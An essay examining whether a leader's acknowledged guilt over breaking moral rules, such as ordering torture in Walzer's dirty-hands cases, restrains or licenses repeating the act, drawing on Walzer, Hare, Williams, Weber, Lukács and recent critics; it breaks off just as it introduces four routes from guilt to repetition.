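# Whether acknowledged guilt restrains or licenses repeated rule-breaking

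## What is being asked and the terms it needs

Most people accept moral rules against acts such as torture, murder and fraud, and most can also imagine a case in which breaking one of those rules would prevent something worse. Philosophers say that someone has "dirty hands" when he does wrong in order to do what is best on the whole. The tradition goes back to Machiavelli, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, but it is widely discussed today because of the American political theorist Michael Walzer, who took the name from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre. Much of the debate since then has been about whether the idea makes sense. A more practical question is whether someone who breaks a serious moral rule for good reasons, and admits that he did wrong, is made more reluctant to break it again by the admission, or more willing.

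Walzer (1973), in *Political Action*, uses two invented cases. In the milder one, a man known for his principles is running in an election he ought to win, but to win he must make a deal with a dishonest ward boss, a local party organiser who can deliver votes. In return, the boss would get a share of the contracts for school construction over the next four years. The candidate puts off his aides when they remind him of the offer and refuses to calculate how it would affect the campaign. Walzer gives him good reasons to hesitate. Some supporters back him because they think he would never make such a deal, and he may suspect that he is tempted more by his own ambition than by the cause. Walzer supposes that we still hope he will overcome his scruples and accept.

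In the graver case, a politician has won office on a promise to end a long colonial war. He travels to the colonial capital to negotiate with the rebels and finds the city in the grip of a terrorist campaign. He must first decide whether to authorise the torture of a captured rebel leader who knows, or probably knows, where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings, set to go off within twenty-four hours. He orders the torture, although he believes that torture is always wrong and said so often and angrily during his campaign.

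Walzer ends the story with a guilty man and the problem of how others should regard him. But both politicians will still be in politics and may face the same kind of choice again. The ward boss will still have votes to deliver at the next election, around when the school contracts run out. The bombing campaign will probably continue after this set of bombs, and the police will capture someone else.

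A leader who thinks he was right to order torture when the bombs were a day from exploding has the same reason to order it if exactly the same thing happens again, so doing it again does not by itself show that guilt has made him readier to break the rule. A weaker case is more revealing, such as a prisoner who might know something, a bomb that may not exist, or an election that matters less. If the leader now agrees to what he would once have refused, his threshold for breaking the rule has dropped. "Slower" and "readier" are best taken as claims about that threshold, and so about the chance that he breaks the rule in a given case.

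How often a leader has reason to break the rules again depends on how much wrongdoing the theory permits. In 1973 Walzer thought it was "often right" for politicians to get their hands dirty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by 2004 he allowed it only when the survival of a whole community was at stake. The ward-boss deal plainly fails that test, and so do the hidden bombs. On the later view, few leaders would have good reason to do such a thing twice. But the leader decides whether he faces such an emergency, and if guilt alters that judgement, a strict test will do little to restrain him.

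### Guilt and its neighbours

In this report, a "crossing" is a serious breach of a moral rule by someone who accepts that rule. Torture by someone who sees nothing wrong with it is terrible, but it is not a crossing.

On the dirty-hands view, even a justified crossing leaves a moral remainder, meaning a wrong or a debt that the good outcome does not cancel. *Seductions of Power* (Hall, 2026) explains the idea with Bernard Williams's phrase "uncancelled moral disagreeableness". Robert Nozick, whom Walzer cites, suggested that the remainder may be a duty to make reparations. Other philosophers think that nothing remains. Kai Nielsen held that an agent facing two evils should always choose the lesser, and that she may feel guilty afterwards without being guilty. This report does not need to settle that dispute, because a leader's next decision depends on what he believes about the last one,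 whether or not he is correct.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* defines guilt as a bad feeling combined with the belief that one did something wrong and is responsible for it. Regret has the feeling without the belief. In an example the entry takes from Edmund Santurri, an army medic must amputate a soldier's leg on the battlefield with too little anaesthetic. She will intensely regret the pain she causes, but she will not think that she did wrong. Both emotions can be mild or severe. To feel guilt, Walzer's politician must therefore believe that he did wrong, not just feel terrible. If he says only that it was a dreadful night and that he wishes there had been another way, he has expressed regret.

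People's feelings of guilt also don't always match whether they did wrong. The same entry describes a careful driver, well within the speed limit, who kills a boy when the boy's sled skids under his car. The driver did nothing wrong but still feels something very like guilt. A leader, meanwhile, can wrong someone badly and feel nothing. Researchers can ask people about their guilt or try to induce it, but they have no comparable way to measure a moral remainder, so the evidence on repeated rule-breaking is about guilt.

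Shame is harder to separate from guilt. Tangney, Stuewig and Mashek (2007), in *Moral Emotions and Moral Behavior*, reviewed research on both as emotions that affect whether people live up to their moral standards. On the usual account, which Tangney did much to develop, guilt means thinking "I did a bad thing" and shame means thinking "I am a bad person". Miceli and Castelfranchi (2018), in *Reconsidering the Differences Between Shame and Guilt*, accept that the two emotions differ but think this distinction is too simple. A person can feel guilty about being a coward, which is a judgement of the self, and can feel ashamed of one particular defect without condemning himself as a whole. They propose that guilt is about responsibility for harm, whereas shame is about falling short of the person one wanted to be. This difference matters for Walzer's leader, who might be deeply ashamed of having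 become a man who orders torture and yet hardly think about the prisoner.

Some experimental evidence supports keeping guilt and shame separate. In *Human neurocomputational mechanisms of guilt-driven and shame-driven altruistic behavior* (2025), participants could give tokens to another person as compensation. Higher ratings of guilt and of shame both went with larger payments, but guilt was the stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.22 against 0.10 for shame. Compensation is different from restraint, though, since a leader could pay the prisoner's family generously and still order the next interrogation in the same week.

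Guilt-proneness is also hard to measure. Miceli and Castelfranchi point out that a common questionnaire on it, the Test of Self-Conscious Affect, asks largely about people's tendency to make amends. Scores on its guilt scale track that tendency but have little or no relation to how much guilt people feel. A study that finds better behaviour among "guilt-prone" people may therefore have found only that people who tend to make amends behave better.

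Acknowledged guilt is guilt that a person admits, to himself or to others, while still holding that breaking the rule was necessary. This belief in necessity makes the effect of guilt on conduct hard to predict. Ordinary repentance includes resolving not to repeat the act. Walzer allows that his politician may repent and do penance, but a man who thinks he had to give the order cannot sincerely promise never to give it again. He has reason to hold back next time because he believes he did wrong, and reason to go ahead because he believes he had no acceptable alternative.

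Guilt works as a licence if feeling or admitting it makes a person more willing to break the rules again than he would otherwise have been. It might, for instance, reassure him that he is still a decent man or make him feel that he has atoned. Psychologists use the term "moral licensing" for a different pattern, in which people behave worse after a *good* deed than they would have without it. That research bears on dirty hands only if the leader counts breaking the rule, or his suffering over it, as something to his credit.

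Psychologists call it moral cleansing when people behave better after a bad deed, as if to make up for it, and moral consistency when they carry on in the same way. According to *Integrating Guilt and Shame into the Self-Concept* (2024), Conway and Peetz found that people who recalled a past wrong in specific terms tended to make up for it, while people who thought about it abstractly tended to act in line with it.

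### Three questions and a hundred leaders

Arguments about guilty leaders often confuse three questions. The first is whether people who feel guilt break rules less often than people who do not. Any difference may be a selection effect, meaning that it comes from the sort of people they are rather than from the guilt. The second is whether guilt changes what a person does next, compared with what the same person would have done without it. This is the causal effect of guilt. The third is whether breaking a rule once makes a person more likely to break one again, whatever they feel about it.

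An invented example shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose 100 leaders each face the same kind of hard case twice. Fifty are scrupulous, and each has a 10% chance of breaking the rule the first time. The other fifty also accept the rule but think that breaking it for a good enough reason isn't wrong, and each has a 60% chance. On average, 5 scrupulous leaders and 30 of the others break the rule the first time. Suppose the 5 all feel guilty and the 30 do not, and that guilt doubles each of the 5 leaders' chance of breaking the rule the second time, from 10% to 20%. The 30 each still have a 60% chance.

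| | Scrupulous leaders | Other leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 50 | 50 |
| Chance of a first crossing | 10% | 60% |
| Expected to cross once | 5 | 30 |
| Chance that a leader who crossed does so again | 20% (10% without guilt) | 60% |
| Expected to cross again | 1 | 18 |

Leaders who feel no guilt break the rule again 60% of the time, three times as often as those who feel guilty, so it is right to say "trust the leader who feels guilty." But guilt also makes the next time easier, because it doubled each guilty leader's chance of repeating, from 10% to 20%. Guilt would have to raise that chance sixfold, to 60%, before guilty leaders repeated as often as the others.

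If the other assumptions stay the same but guilt restrains, halving the scrupulous leaders' chance of repeating to 5%, an observer still finds that guilty leaders repeat less than guiltless ones. The guilty now repeat 5% of the time instead of 20%, and the guiltless still repeat 60% of the time. The observer cannot tell from this comparison whether guilt helped or hurt, because he doesn't know what the scrupulous leaders would have done without it.

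The relevant answer depends on who is asking. A voter choosing between two candidates can reasonably prefer the scrupulous one because he is much less likely to break a rule in the first place, even if guilt would make him somewhat worse after a first violation. A leader who has already ordered a violation needs to know how guilt is affecting his judgement, and he has no reason to trust that judgement just because leaders who feel no guilt are worse.

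The effect of the first crossing itself is just as easy to misread. If neither guilt nor experience changes any of the hundred leaders, about 53% of the 35 who crossed once will cross on the second occasion, compared with about 25% of the 65 who did not. A past crossing appears to double the risk because the leaders who crossed were mostly those who were readier to cross to begin with.

Criminologists have tried for decades to explain why people who have offended before are more likely to be offending now. Nagin and Paternoster (2000), in *Population Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, noted that at least two processes could explain the pattern. People may differ in a lasting tendency to offend (population heterogeneity), or the earlier offence may itself change the person, for example by weakening his inhibitions (state dependence). Their earlier study, *On the Relationship of Past and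 Future Participation in Delinquency* (1991), tried to separate the two using three waves of a panel survey. Earlier delinquency was still positively related to later delinquency after they allowed for unmeasured differences between people. That is a reason to take state dependence seriously, though delinquency is very different from a head of government ordering torture.

In politics, a first crossing can also change the next choice for reasons that have little to do with conscience. The ward boss now knows something that could ruin the candidate. The leader who ordered torture now has a legal memo and interrogators who have done it before. Suppose these circumstances alone would raise a scrupulous leader's chance of crossing again from 10% to 30%, but guilt lowers it to 20%. His record would look the same as that of the leader in the table, whom guilt made worse, even though guilt restrained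 him. A biography that shows a man crossing, confessing and crossing again is therefore consistent with guilt having either effect.

The argument that guilt restrains people draws on Walzer, Williams and the British philosopher R. M. Hare. The argument that it frees them to continue draws on the German sociologist Max Weber, the Hungarian Marxist Georg Lukács and recent critics of the dirty-hands theory. Experiments on guilt, moral licensing and amends can come closer to isolating cause, but they mostly involve small wrongs. Histories of killers, leaders and revolutionaries deal with grave wrongs, but the effects of selection, guilt and the first violation itself are much harder to separate in them.

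## The case that guilt restrains: Walzer, Hare and Williams

In his 1973 article, Walzer writes that a good man who feels guilty about breaking moral rules "will never be in a hurry to override" them. He is summarising a utilitarian argument that he goes on to criticise, though the sentence read alone looks like his own reason for wanting leaders who feel guilt. Two sentences earlier he quotes R. M. Hare. Utilitarians hold that the right act is whichever does the most good for everyone it affects.

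### A utilitarian use for guilt

Utilitarians have trouble explaining why a politician who ordered torture for good reasons should feel guilty. If the order did the most good, they consider it right, so he has nothing to feel guilty about. Some utilitarians might accept this and drop moral rules altogether, judging each case afresh. Others might keep the rules as guidelines, which summarize what has worked before and warn people to calculate carefully before doing something unusual. Walzer notes that a man who breaks a guideline after careful thought could properly feel proud, especially if he knows that others would have worried without acting.

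Walzer thinks people do not treat moral rules as guidelines. When they break one, they usually offer an excuse as well as a justification, and by offering an excuse they admit a fault. His example is Hamlet's line "I must be cruel only to be kind", in which Hamlet claims that his cruelty will do good but still calls it cruelty.

A subtler utilitarian can allow for this by arguing that guilt is useful because people calculate badly. If everyone lied whenever a lie seemed to do more good than harm, they would often be wrong. Most people therefore do better to follow the rules without calculating too finely, and to care about a rule more than its usefulness in any one case warrants. Someone who cares that much about a rule will feel guilty when he breaks it, even if breaking it is right. That guilt will keep him from breaking it until he has no alternative and the disaster he fears is close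 and almost certain.

Walzer's own politician might not meet this demanding standard, because the rebel leader in his story only "knows or probably knows" where the bombs are.

Hare (1972), in *Rules of war and moral reasoning*, which Walzer quotes, argued that we should teach and reinforce general principles because they form good character, and that more specific principles can help with particular cases. Walzer asks what happens to a person's guilt when he learns why he was taught to feel it.

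### Whether the feeling survives the explanation

Suppose a philosopher tells a guilty politician that he did nothing wrong and that his guilt is merely a useful habit. The politician may reject this explanation and go on feeling guilty. If he accepts it and stops feeling guilty, he also loses the restraint that guilt provided. Walzer thinks that the more fully people accept this utilitarian account, the less guilt they are likely to feel, though he admits that some will go on feeling guilty out of "superstitious anxiety" even after agreeing that they did nothing wrong.

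He also thinks the utilitarian position is unfair to the politician. Guilt hurts, and on the utilitarian account the man who feels it is innocent, so decent people ought to help him get over it. If they succeed, they remove the feeling that was supposed to restrain him.

Hare (1978), in *Moral Conflicts*, does not mention Walzer, but describes someone who accepts the whole utilitarian explanation and still feels guilty. Hare imagines crossing the Berlin Wall with a young woman, Fräulein Schmidt, hidden in his luggage. Her father has already escaped to the West, and the East German police will put pressure on her if they catch her. When the guards ask what is in the trunk, Hare lies. He is quite sure he ought to lie, and even thinks he is being heroic, but he feels guilty as well as afraid. He says he would be a morally worse man if he did not feel guilty.

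He explains this by distinguishing two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people rely on simple principles learned growing up, such as not lying and keeping promises. The principles must be simple because people have to learn them and apply them to situations that differ in detail. Hare compares this to driving, which nobody could do if he had to work out from scratch, at every moment, what to do with the steering wheel and the brake. At the critical level, a person considers one case in full detail and looks for a judgement that he could accept whichever of the people involved he happened to be. Hare thinks that this method gives the same answers as utilitarianism. People need critical thinking to choose their simple principles and to decide what to do when two of them conflict.

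For Hare, guilt belongs to the intuitive level. A person cannot undo his upbringing by concluding that a particular lie is justified, which Hare says is why lie detectors work. Hare also objects to calling moral principles "rules of thumb", because an engineer uses a rule of thumb to save time and feels nothing when he sets it aside, whereas a well-brought-up person who breaks a promise feels compunction. Hare uses that word for discomfort before or during an act, as distinct from remorse, which comes afterwards.

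If Hare is right, what Walzer calls superstitious anxiety may be quite ordinary. Walzer could still be right that guilt weakens as people come to accept the utilitarian account of it, but both philosophers offer only invented cases as evidence on that point. Testing it would require measuring how guilty people feel before and after they become convinced that their guilt is only useful.

The feeling might also survive but lose its influence. A leader who thinks his guilt is left over from childhood could feel it and ignore it, as a nervous flyer ignores his fear and boards the plane. Hare also answers this in his lecture. Under stress, he says, people easily "cook" their critical thinking to suit their own interests. A man in trouble persuades himself that a lie will do him a lot of good and others little harm, when an impartial observer would see that the harm is much greater. Firm moral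 habits help protect against this. A leader who understands the danger has a reason to heed his guilt even if he doubts that he is guilty, because it may be a sign that he has cooked the calculation.

How much notice he should take is harder to say. Hare imagines an "archangel" with superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, who could rely on critical thinking alone, and a "prole" who is incapable of it. Real people fall in between, and each has to judge how far he can trust himself to think like the archangel. Hare says that philosophy cannot settle this. That is a problem for the restraint claim, because the leader who most needs restraining is likely to overrate his own judgement, and breaking a rule once with good results could easily make him rate it higher.

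Hare and Walzer would also expect a guilty leader to admit different things. Hare allows that, in one sense of "ought", the smuggler thinks he ought not to lie. But on reflection the smuggler is convinced he is doing nothing wrong, so he can admit that he feels guilty but hardly that he did wrong. Walzer's politician believes he committed a crime and says so.

Walzer uses firing squads to show why this matters. Some squads load a few rifles with blanks so that no member knows whether he fired a lethal shot. Walzer approves of this when the men believe the execution is right, because it spares them guilt they don't deserve. He then imagines a man who believes the prisoner is innocent but takes part for some overriding reason. If the blanks comfort this man, Walzer says, his belief was never serious. Guilt that rests on really believing one has done wrong should be harder to remove with such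 a trick. The same would apply if an organisation divided an interrogation among a lawyer, a guard and a doctor so that none of them felt responsible. That might remove the guilt Hare describes, but a leader who believed he had done wrong would still know what he had ordered. The claim that this belief makes guilt harder to remove is also psychological, and Walzer supports it only with an invented case.

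### What Walzer himself holds

Walzer's main claim is that guilt is evidence of a leader's character. He says that a politician who ordered torture can show that he is not too good for politics, and that he is good enough for it, only by acknowledging and bearing his guilt. This is also why Walzer wants the candidate who makes the deal with the ward boss to be scrupulous. His argument is about which leader to choose, and it leaves open how guilt will affect the candidate when the ward boss returns with another deal.

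Walzer comes closer to a claim about restraint at the end of the article. Politicians can never be certain they have found the best way to get the results they want, so they will sometimes commit crimes they only *think* they ought to commit. He does not want them to do so "too quickly or too often", and he concludes that the rules must "be rightly valued".

The restraint Walzer has in mind comes largely from other people. He does not rely on the leader's conscience to keep moral rules valued, and he suspects some leaders who suffer over their crimes of masochism or hypocrisy. He is drawn to Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, in which Russian terrorists kill and then accept execution, because it makes the audience imagine a penalty that fits the crime. Politicians who break moral rules for reasons of state rarely face one, so Walzer thinks the rest of us have to uphold the rules through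 argument and political activity.

In a footnote on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, Walzer doubts that anguish alone does much to restrain politicians. As Walzer reads him, Merleau-Ponty holds that a politician who does something terrible must wait to see how it turns out. If the good he hoped for arrives, he can stop feeling guilty, and if it doesn't, he has committed a crime. Walzer compares this politician to an anxious gambler and says that such anxiety is not much of a barrier to terrible crimes. The politician Walzer admires believes that what he did was wrong even if it worked.

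Walzer (1988) gave a stronger picture of restraint in *Emergency ethics*, a lecture at the US Air Force Academy that he republished in 2004. A morally strong leader understands why it is wrong to kill the innocent and refuses "again and again, until the heavens are about to fall". Then he does it and becomes a moral criminal. In this account, the leader's understanding of the wrong restrains him before he first breaks the rule, and he becomes guilty only when he breaks it. Walzer's description ends before the leader has to decide whether to do it again.

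Walzer also says in "Emergency Ethics" that no bookkeeper could strike "such a moral balance", a line that Finlay (2023) uses as an epigraph in *Political Violence*. If no calculation can determine when an emergency is grave enough, much depends on how reluctant the leader is to conclude that it is.

Walzer's main historical example offers little support for the claim that guilt restrains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that bombing German cities was gravely immoral but justified early in the Second World War, when a Nazi victory seemed likely. Walzer gives no date for the end of that period, but the entry puts it at roughly the end of 1941. He thought the later bombing of cities was simply immoral. On his account, then, the bombing continued for years after the emergency that justified it had passed. This doesn't refute the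 claim, because the men who ordered the later raids may have felt no guilt. But if guilt is to restrain leaders at all, it would have to do so in cases like this.

### Williams on reluctance

In *Politics and Moral Character* (1978), Williams asked what sorts of people we should want as politicians. He worried about those who find it too easy to do unpleasant things when they are right. Most of his examples are less dramatic than torture. They include misleading statements, broken promises, alliances with distasteful people and, for politicians in important positions, coercion that may extend to blackmail.

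Williams separates these acts from ordinary exceptions to a rule. If a man breaks a routine promise to save a drowning child, he has no reason to feel uneasy, and the person he let down has no complaint once he hears why. When a politician lies to people or bullies them for a worthy cause, they may understand why he did it, but they can still justly complain that he wronged them. A politician who sincerely thought they had misunderstood would be the sort of person who worries Williams.

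Williams's central claim is that only politicians who are reluctant to do morally disagreeable things when they are really necessary have much chance of *not* doing them when they are unnecessary. He values reluctance because it prevents unnecessary wrongs. He is not asking for politicians who are as ruthless as the rest but unhappy about it, and he remarks that sackcloth is not suitable dress for politicians, least of all successful ones.

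Williams's main reason is that nobody has a disposition simply to get it right every time. Judgement depends on habits of feeling, and a politician cannot expect to feel reluctant only when the act is unnecessary. He also makes decisions among colleagues, whose shared habits affect what anyone is willing to suggest. A minister who expects the others to be appalled by blackmail may never propose it. If he expects them not to mind, he probably will, and a colleague who objects may be ignored. Hare could accept all of this, including Williams's claim that a habit of reluctance is "an essential obstacle against the happy acceptance of the intolerable".

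Williams's other reason is more controversial. He thinks reluctance is the correct response even when the act is necessary, because the moral objection to the act still stands. This reluctance includes both hesitation beforehand and real disquiet when the politician reaches his answer. Utilitarians can welcome the habit of reluctance because it is useful, but Williams argues that they cannot make sense of it as a response to a moral objection that still stands, since the only objections they recognise are those they weigh in working out which act is best.

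In his lecture, Hare replies to Williams about a related example, in which a man can save nineteen innocent people by shooting one. Hare says that of course we all have qualms about shooting him, because we have rightly learned to condemn killing innocent people, and a utilitarian can explain why that is a good thing to learn. He agrees that decent people would conclude that they should shoot only with the greatest repugnance. So Hare and Williams expect much the same feelings from a decent man but disagree about whether those feelings reflect a real moral loss. Their disagreement affects restraint only if people who think their reluctance is accurate feel it for longer, or give it more weight, than people who think it is the result of good training. That could be true, but neither of them provides evidence for it.

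Williams also explains why political reasoning especially needs restraint. A politician who looks only at consequences multiplies the size of a benefit by its probability. In politics the benefits are very large, or politicians can easily think they are, so even a small probability can be enough to justify an act. To take invented figures, suppose that torturing a prisoner has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 10,000 people. On average it saves ten lives, which looks like a good exchange. But in 999 cases out of 1,000 the interrogators torture someone and save nobody, so a minister who was reluctant to order torture would want better odds.

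At the end of the essay, Williams turns to murder and torture, and rejects the common belief that nobody should order an act he would not be prepared to do himself. He warns that a politician who is prepared to do such things himself might be far too willing to order them. On that view, power over interrogators is safer with someone who could not torture a prisoner himself. But someone who never enters the cell may also find the order easy to sign, so squeamishness about torturing protects the prisoner only if it extends to ordering torture.

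### The claim in steps

The following version of the claim that guilt restrains combines what Hare, Walzer and Williams say with the extra steps it needs to cover repeated rule-breaking.

1. A leader who accepts a moral rule is reluctant to break it and feels guilty if he does, even when he thinks he is justified. This is empirical.
2. He expects to feel guiltier if he breaks the rule than if he keeps it and lets the harm happen. This is empirical.
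3. He therefore demands a stronger case before he breaks it, with a nearer danger, better evidence and no other way out. This is empirical.
4. Leaders believe that they must break a rule more often than they really must, and the needless crossings that caution prevents matter more than the necessary ones it also prevents. The first half is empirical and the second is a value judgement.
5. After he has broken the rule once, his guilt strengthens his reluctance, or at least keeps it from fading as much as it otherwise would. This is empirical.
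6. So he is slower to break the rule again than he would have been without the guilt.

In Walzer's 1973 article, a politician who refuses to break a moral rule remains innocent, although he may fail in the duties of his office. If leaders see it that way, the prospect of guilt always favours refusal. But a leader deciding whether to have a prisoner tortured to find hidden bombs may also imagine meeting the families of people the bombs killed. If he expects to feel guiltier about those deaths than about the prisoner, the prospect of guilt will push him towards ordering the torture.

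The fourth step depends on how often leaders are wrong and how much harm their mistakes do. Suppose a leader is convinced on twenty occasions that he must break a rule, and he is right on four of them. If reluctance stops him half the time, whether or not he is right, it prevents eight needless violations and two necessary ones. That is a good result if each violation is a lie to parliament and holding back when he was right means a lost vote, but it may be a terrible one if holding back in those two cases lets bombs go off in apartment buildings. Reluctance works better if it makes him examine the evidence more closely, so that he holds back mostly when he is wrong.

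The fifth step is to separate the popular version of the claim from the philosophers' versions. People who say that a guilty leader can be trusted with a second decision are relying on guilt *after* the act. Williams relies on reluctance *before* it and disquiet while the politician decides. He could be entirely right about which politicians are safer to appoint even if guilt over breaking a rule once did nothing to restrain them from doing it again. The refusals of Walzer's morally strong leader also come before he breaks the rule.

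Hare comes closest to discussing what happens afterwards. He says that people can go on holding a principle after making an exception to it, which is why the smuggler can lie to the border guards and remain an honest man. But he also says that our moral intuitions come from both our upbringing and our past experience of making decisions. A leader who has ordered torture and seen the police find the bombs in time may learn from that experience that torture works and that he is able to order it. His guilt would have to outweigh that lesson to restrain him when the police bring in the next prisoner.

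## The case that guilt licenses: Weber's suffering servant, Lukács and recent critics

A leader who has suffered guilt over having one prisoner tortured may find it easier to have the next one tortured, because he has learned that he can live with the guilt or because he thinks his suffering gives him the right. Walzer suspected something like this of the politician Max Weber described at the end of his lecture "Politics as a Vocation".

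### A price the leader sets himself

Weber's politician uses violence to do good, though he knows it is wrong and believes he gives up his soul by using it. In Walzer's reading, he suffers for his choices while he makes them and for the rest of his life. Walzer calls him a "suffering servant", the traditional name for a figure in the Book of Isaiah who suffers for the sake of others.

The servant lies, schemes and sends people to their deaths with a heavy heart, and he says that nobody can know how much his duty makes him suffer. Walzer agrees that nobody can, because "he himself fixes the price he pays". No one else can tell him that he has suffered too little. Walzer says that only the servant's capacity for suffering limits his crimes, when our capacity for suffering ought to limit them. A leader who recovers within a week can therefore bear to commit more crimes than one who broods for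 years, although their prisoners suffer just as much.

Weber did try to restrain the suffering servant. Hall points out that Weber called vanity the "mortal enemy" of good political conduct and wanted politicians to answer for the actual results of their decisions as well as the intended ones. Weber also admired the mature politician who at some point refuses to go further and says, "Here I stand; I can do no other." Walzer complains that Weber never says where that point is, which leaves the servant to decide that too.

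Suffering can also deter, however. If a leader would otherwise feel nothing, having to suffer for each order gives him a reason to give fewer. Suffering makes him readier to order torture only if he would otherwise have ruled it out and now thinks he may order it if he is willing to suffer. The same guilt could therefore restrain a leader with few scruples and license one with many, such as the politician Walzer admires.

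The anxious gambler in Walzer's footnote on Merleau-Ponty, by contrast, thinks that a good outcome would cancel his crime. He therefore has a reason to do whatever brings that outcome nearer, including committing another crime, just as a losing gambler often raises his stake. Walzer's own view would remove this motive. He says history has "no powers of absolution", though the victims might forgive. A politician who shared this view could not expect to redeem an act of torture by winning the war.

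### Lukács: guilt as a sacrifice

Georg Lukács, a philosopher and literary critic before he became a Marxist, went further than Weber and made guilt part of the case for killing. According to Monthly Review's *Lukács and the Tragedy of Revolution* (2022), a sympathetic account, he had rejected Bolshevism in a 1918 essay because it assumed that good could come from evil. He joined the Hungarian Communist Party that December and wrote his defence of revolutionary violence between January and March 1919.

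In *Tactics and Ethics*, Lukács (1919) separates whether a tactic will help bring about socialism from whether a person can answer to his conscience for taking part. He thinks Marxists inherited from Hegel a habit of ignoring conscience.

In Lukács's view, each person must act as if the fate of the world depended on what he does or fails to do, and being only one person is no excuse. Anyone who chooses communism must answer for every person who dies for him in the struggle, as if he had killed them all himself. But anyone who defends capitalism must answer in the same way for the wars and oppression that Lukács expects to follow, and anyone who stays out of politics must answer for that too.

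Lukács argues that even when every choice brings guilt, people can still choose correctly or incorrectly, and that the standard is sacrifice. A person chooses correctly when he gives up his "inferior self" for a higher idea, which for a socialist is the historical mission of the working class. Lukács takes his example from a novel by Boris Savinkov, who had led a group of Russian terrorists. In the novel, murder is an unpardonable sin that the terrorist must still commit, and he sacrifices his life, his purity and his soul for his brethren. Lukács concludes that only someone who accepts without reservation that murder is never permissible can commit a murder that is "truly — and tragically — moral".

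Read strictly, this conclusion narrows who may kill. Lukács says that a killer must believe murder is absolutely wrong, not that this belief is enough. But a reader who holds it and already thinks that history requires the killing has little left to stop him, because Lukács has made the belief that ought to restrain him one of his qualifications for killing.

Lukács also does away with the caution that Walzer wanted. He admits that science can establish only that the time for socialism may have come, not that it has. Yet he says that a socialist who seizes the possibility has "no choice and no hesitation".

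The argument is harder to sustain when the killer has to kill again. If he sacrifices his purity, he gives it up with the first murder and has much less to give up with the next. By Lukács's own standard, the later murders should be harder to defend because they involve a smaller sacrifice, though the killer may notice only that they are easier to bear.

Lukács ends with a line from Friedrich Hebbel's play about Judith, the biblical widow who saves her city by killing an enemy general. If God has placed a sin between her and the deed, she asks, who is she to escape it? In the longer passage printed in Monthly Review, she also asks, "Is not my deed worth as much as it costs me?" She may mean only that saving the city is worth what she will suffer. She may also mean that her suffering shows how much the deed is worth. If so, a killing is easier to justify the more it hurts the killer.

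### What Lukács did in 1919

During the short-lived Hungarian Soviet Republic, Lukács was deputy commissar for education and culture, and an "ethical group" within the party leadership met around him to discuss Hebbel's play. Monthly Review quotes the memoirs of József Lengyel, a communist writer, who recalled the group deciding that communists should "take the sins of the world" upon themselves to save it. They reasoned that God had ordered Judith to kill and might likewise order communists to destroy the bourgeoisie, "both metaphorically and physically".

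Lukács also served as a political commissar with the army, and in that post he ordered a decimation, the execution of some of a unit's soldiers to punish the whole unit. *Életrajz életre-halálra* (Sümegi, 2024), a Hungarian essay on the rival versions of Lukács's life, reports what he said about it in interviews he taped shortly before he died. He thought the decimation had been right and necessary in the circumstances, and maintained that nothing he did in those months conflicted with his own morality or with basic moral principles. He stressed that he had made sure the soldiers got their letters and had regularly inspected the field kitchens.

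The killer in "Tactics and Ethics" knows that he has committed an unpardonable sin, but Lukács in old age confessed no guilt over the executions. In the same interviews, Sümegi relates, he said he was still ashamed of having once told a teacher that another boy hit him first.

Lukács's guilt over the soldiers may have faded in fifty years, he may have kept it to himself, or he may have written about guilt without feeling much of it. Sümegi regards these late recollections largely as a defence of his life and says that he would not, could not or dared not discuss his old feelings and dilemmas. Lukács also distrusted such memories, and in an excerpt from the interviews, *Georg Lukács During War and Revolution* (2017), he says that people tend to "stylize their past". He had wondered whether he really opposed the First World War from the start, until he found a letter from August 1914 that confirmed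 it. A similar letter from 1919 would be better evidence of whether he felt guilty than the interviews are.

Lukács's order shows that he could write that murder is never permissible and, within months, have soldiers executed in a way he would later call right. It doesn't establish that guilt made him readier to kill, because a commissar with no interest in guilt might have given the same order for military reasons.

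### Critics of the dirty-hands theory

Edward Hall's "Seductions of Power" criticizes the dirty-hands theory itself. Hall thinks philosophers present politicians with dirty hands as martyrs who ruin themselves for everyone else, and that vain politicians will find this attractive. A man who longs to feel he is shaping history can tell himself that a cruel decision is a noble sacrifice. Hall quotes the writer Ariel Dorfman, who says that torturers generally regard themselves as patriots who protect the public and suffer "perhaps some sleepless nights" for it.

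Officials who want permission to torture will always say that this time it is necessary. Hall thinks a responsible politician who knows how often rulers have falsely claimed this would be extremely hard to persuade, which is close to what Williams hoped for from reluctant politicians. Hall also worries that citizens who learn to expect dirty hands from good leaders may watch them less closely, and citizens seldom have enough information to judge whether an act was necessary. A leader could then more easily get away with repeating the act, even if guilt had no effect on his own judgement.

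Hall notes that several former British ministers, including two prime ministers, cited the ticking-bomb example when they discussed torture before a parliamentary committee. So politicians know the example, though it may not have made any of them more willing to allow torture. Hall's argument is about the effects of absorbing a theory, but a leader can feel guilty without having heard of it.

In *Dirty Hands and Suffering*, Tillyris (2019) denies that a good politician must suffer. He considers dirty hands a lasting condition of politics, because anyone who stays in office will have to do wrong again, and he thinks philosophers are mistaken to treat it as an episode that interrupts an otherwise innocent life. If each occasion brought real anguish, a decent person might eventually stop feeling it or leave politics. Tillyris cites the philosopher János Kis's warning that politicians may grow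 increasingly indifferent to the wrongs they do. They might then lose the ability to tell a necessary wrong from ordinary sleaze.

Tillyris prefers politicians who know the bad consequences of their choices and accept them calmly. His models include Hoederer, the communist leader in Sartre's play, and Winston Churchill. Walzer suspected Hoederer of being a suffering servant, but Tillyris replies that Hoederer wants to do what he does and shows no torment over it. Churchill called for "an absolutely devastating, exterminating attack" on Germany by heavy bombers and wrote of the "inward excitement" of weighing terrible things.

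Speeches and memoirs are poor evidence of private anguish, and Tillyris considers the objection that Churchill may have hidden his suffering to keep up morale. But if Tillyris is right, Churchill repeatedly made terrible decisions without guilt, so his record cannot show that guilt licenses rule-breaking. And if most politicians' guilt fades, as Kis fears, it won't restrain or license them for long.

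Guilt may impair a person's judgement while it lasts. A leader who has had a man tortured wants badly to believe that he had no choice. If he refuses his officials' next request, he may start to think that he could have refused the last one, whereas approving it lets him go on believing that men in his position must do such things. His guilt therefore gives him a motive to skew his calculations to get the answer he wants, although Hare hoped that guilt would warn a leader when he had done so.

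### Four routes from guilt to repetition

These criticisms suggest four ways in which guilt could lead someone to break a rule again, and they call for different evidence.

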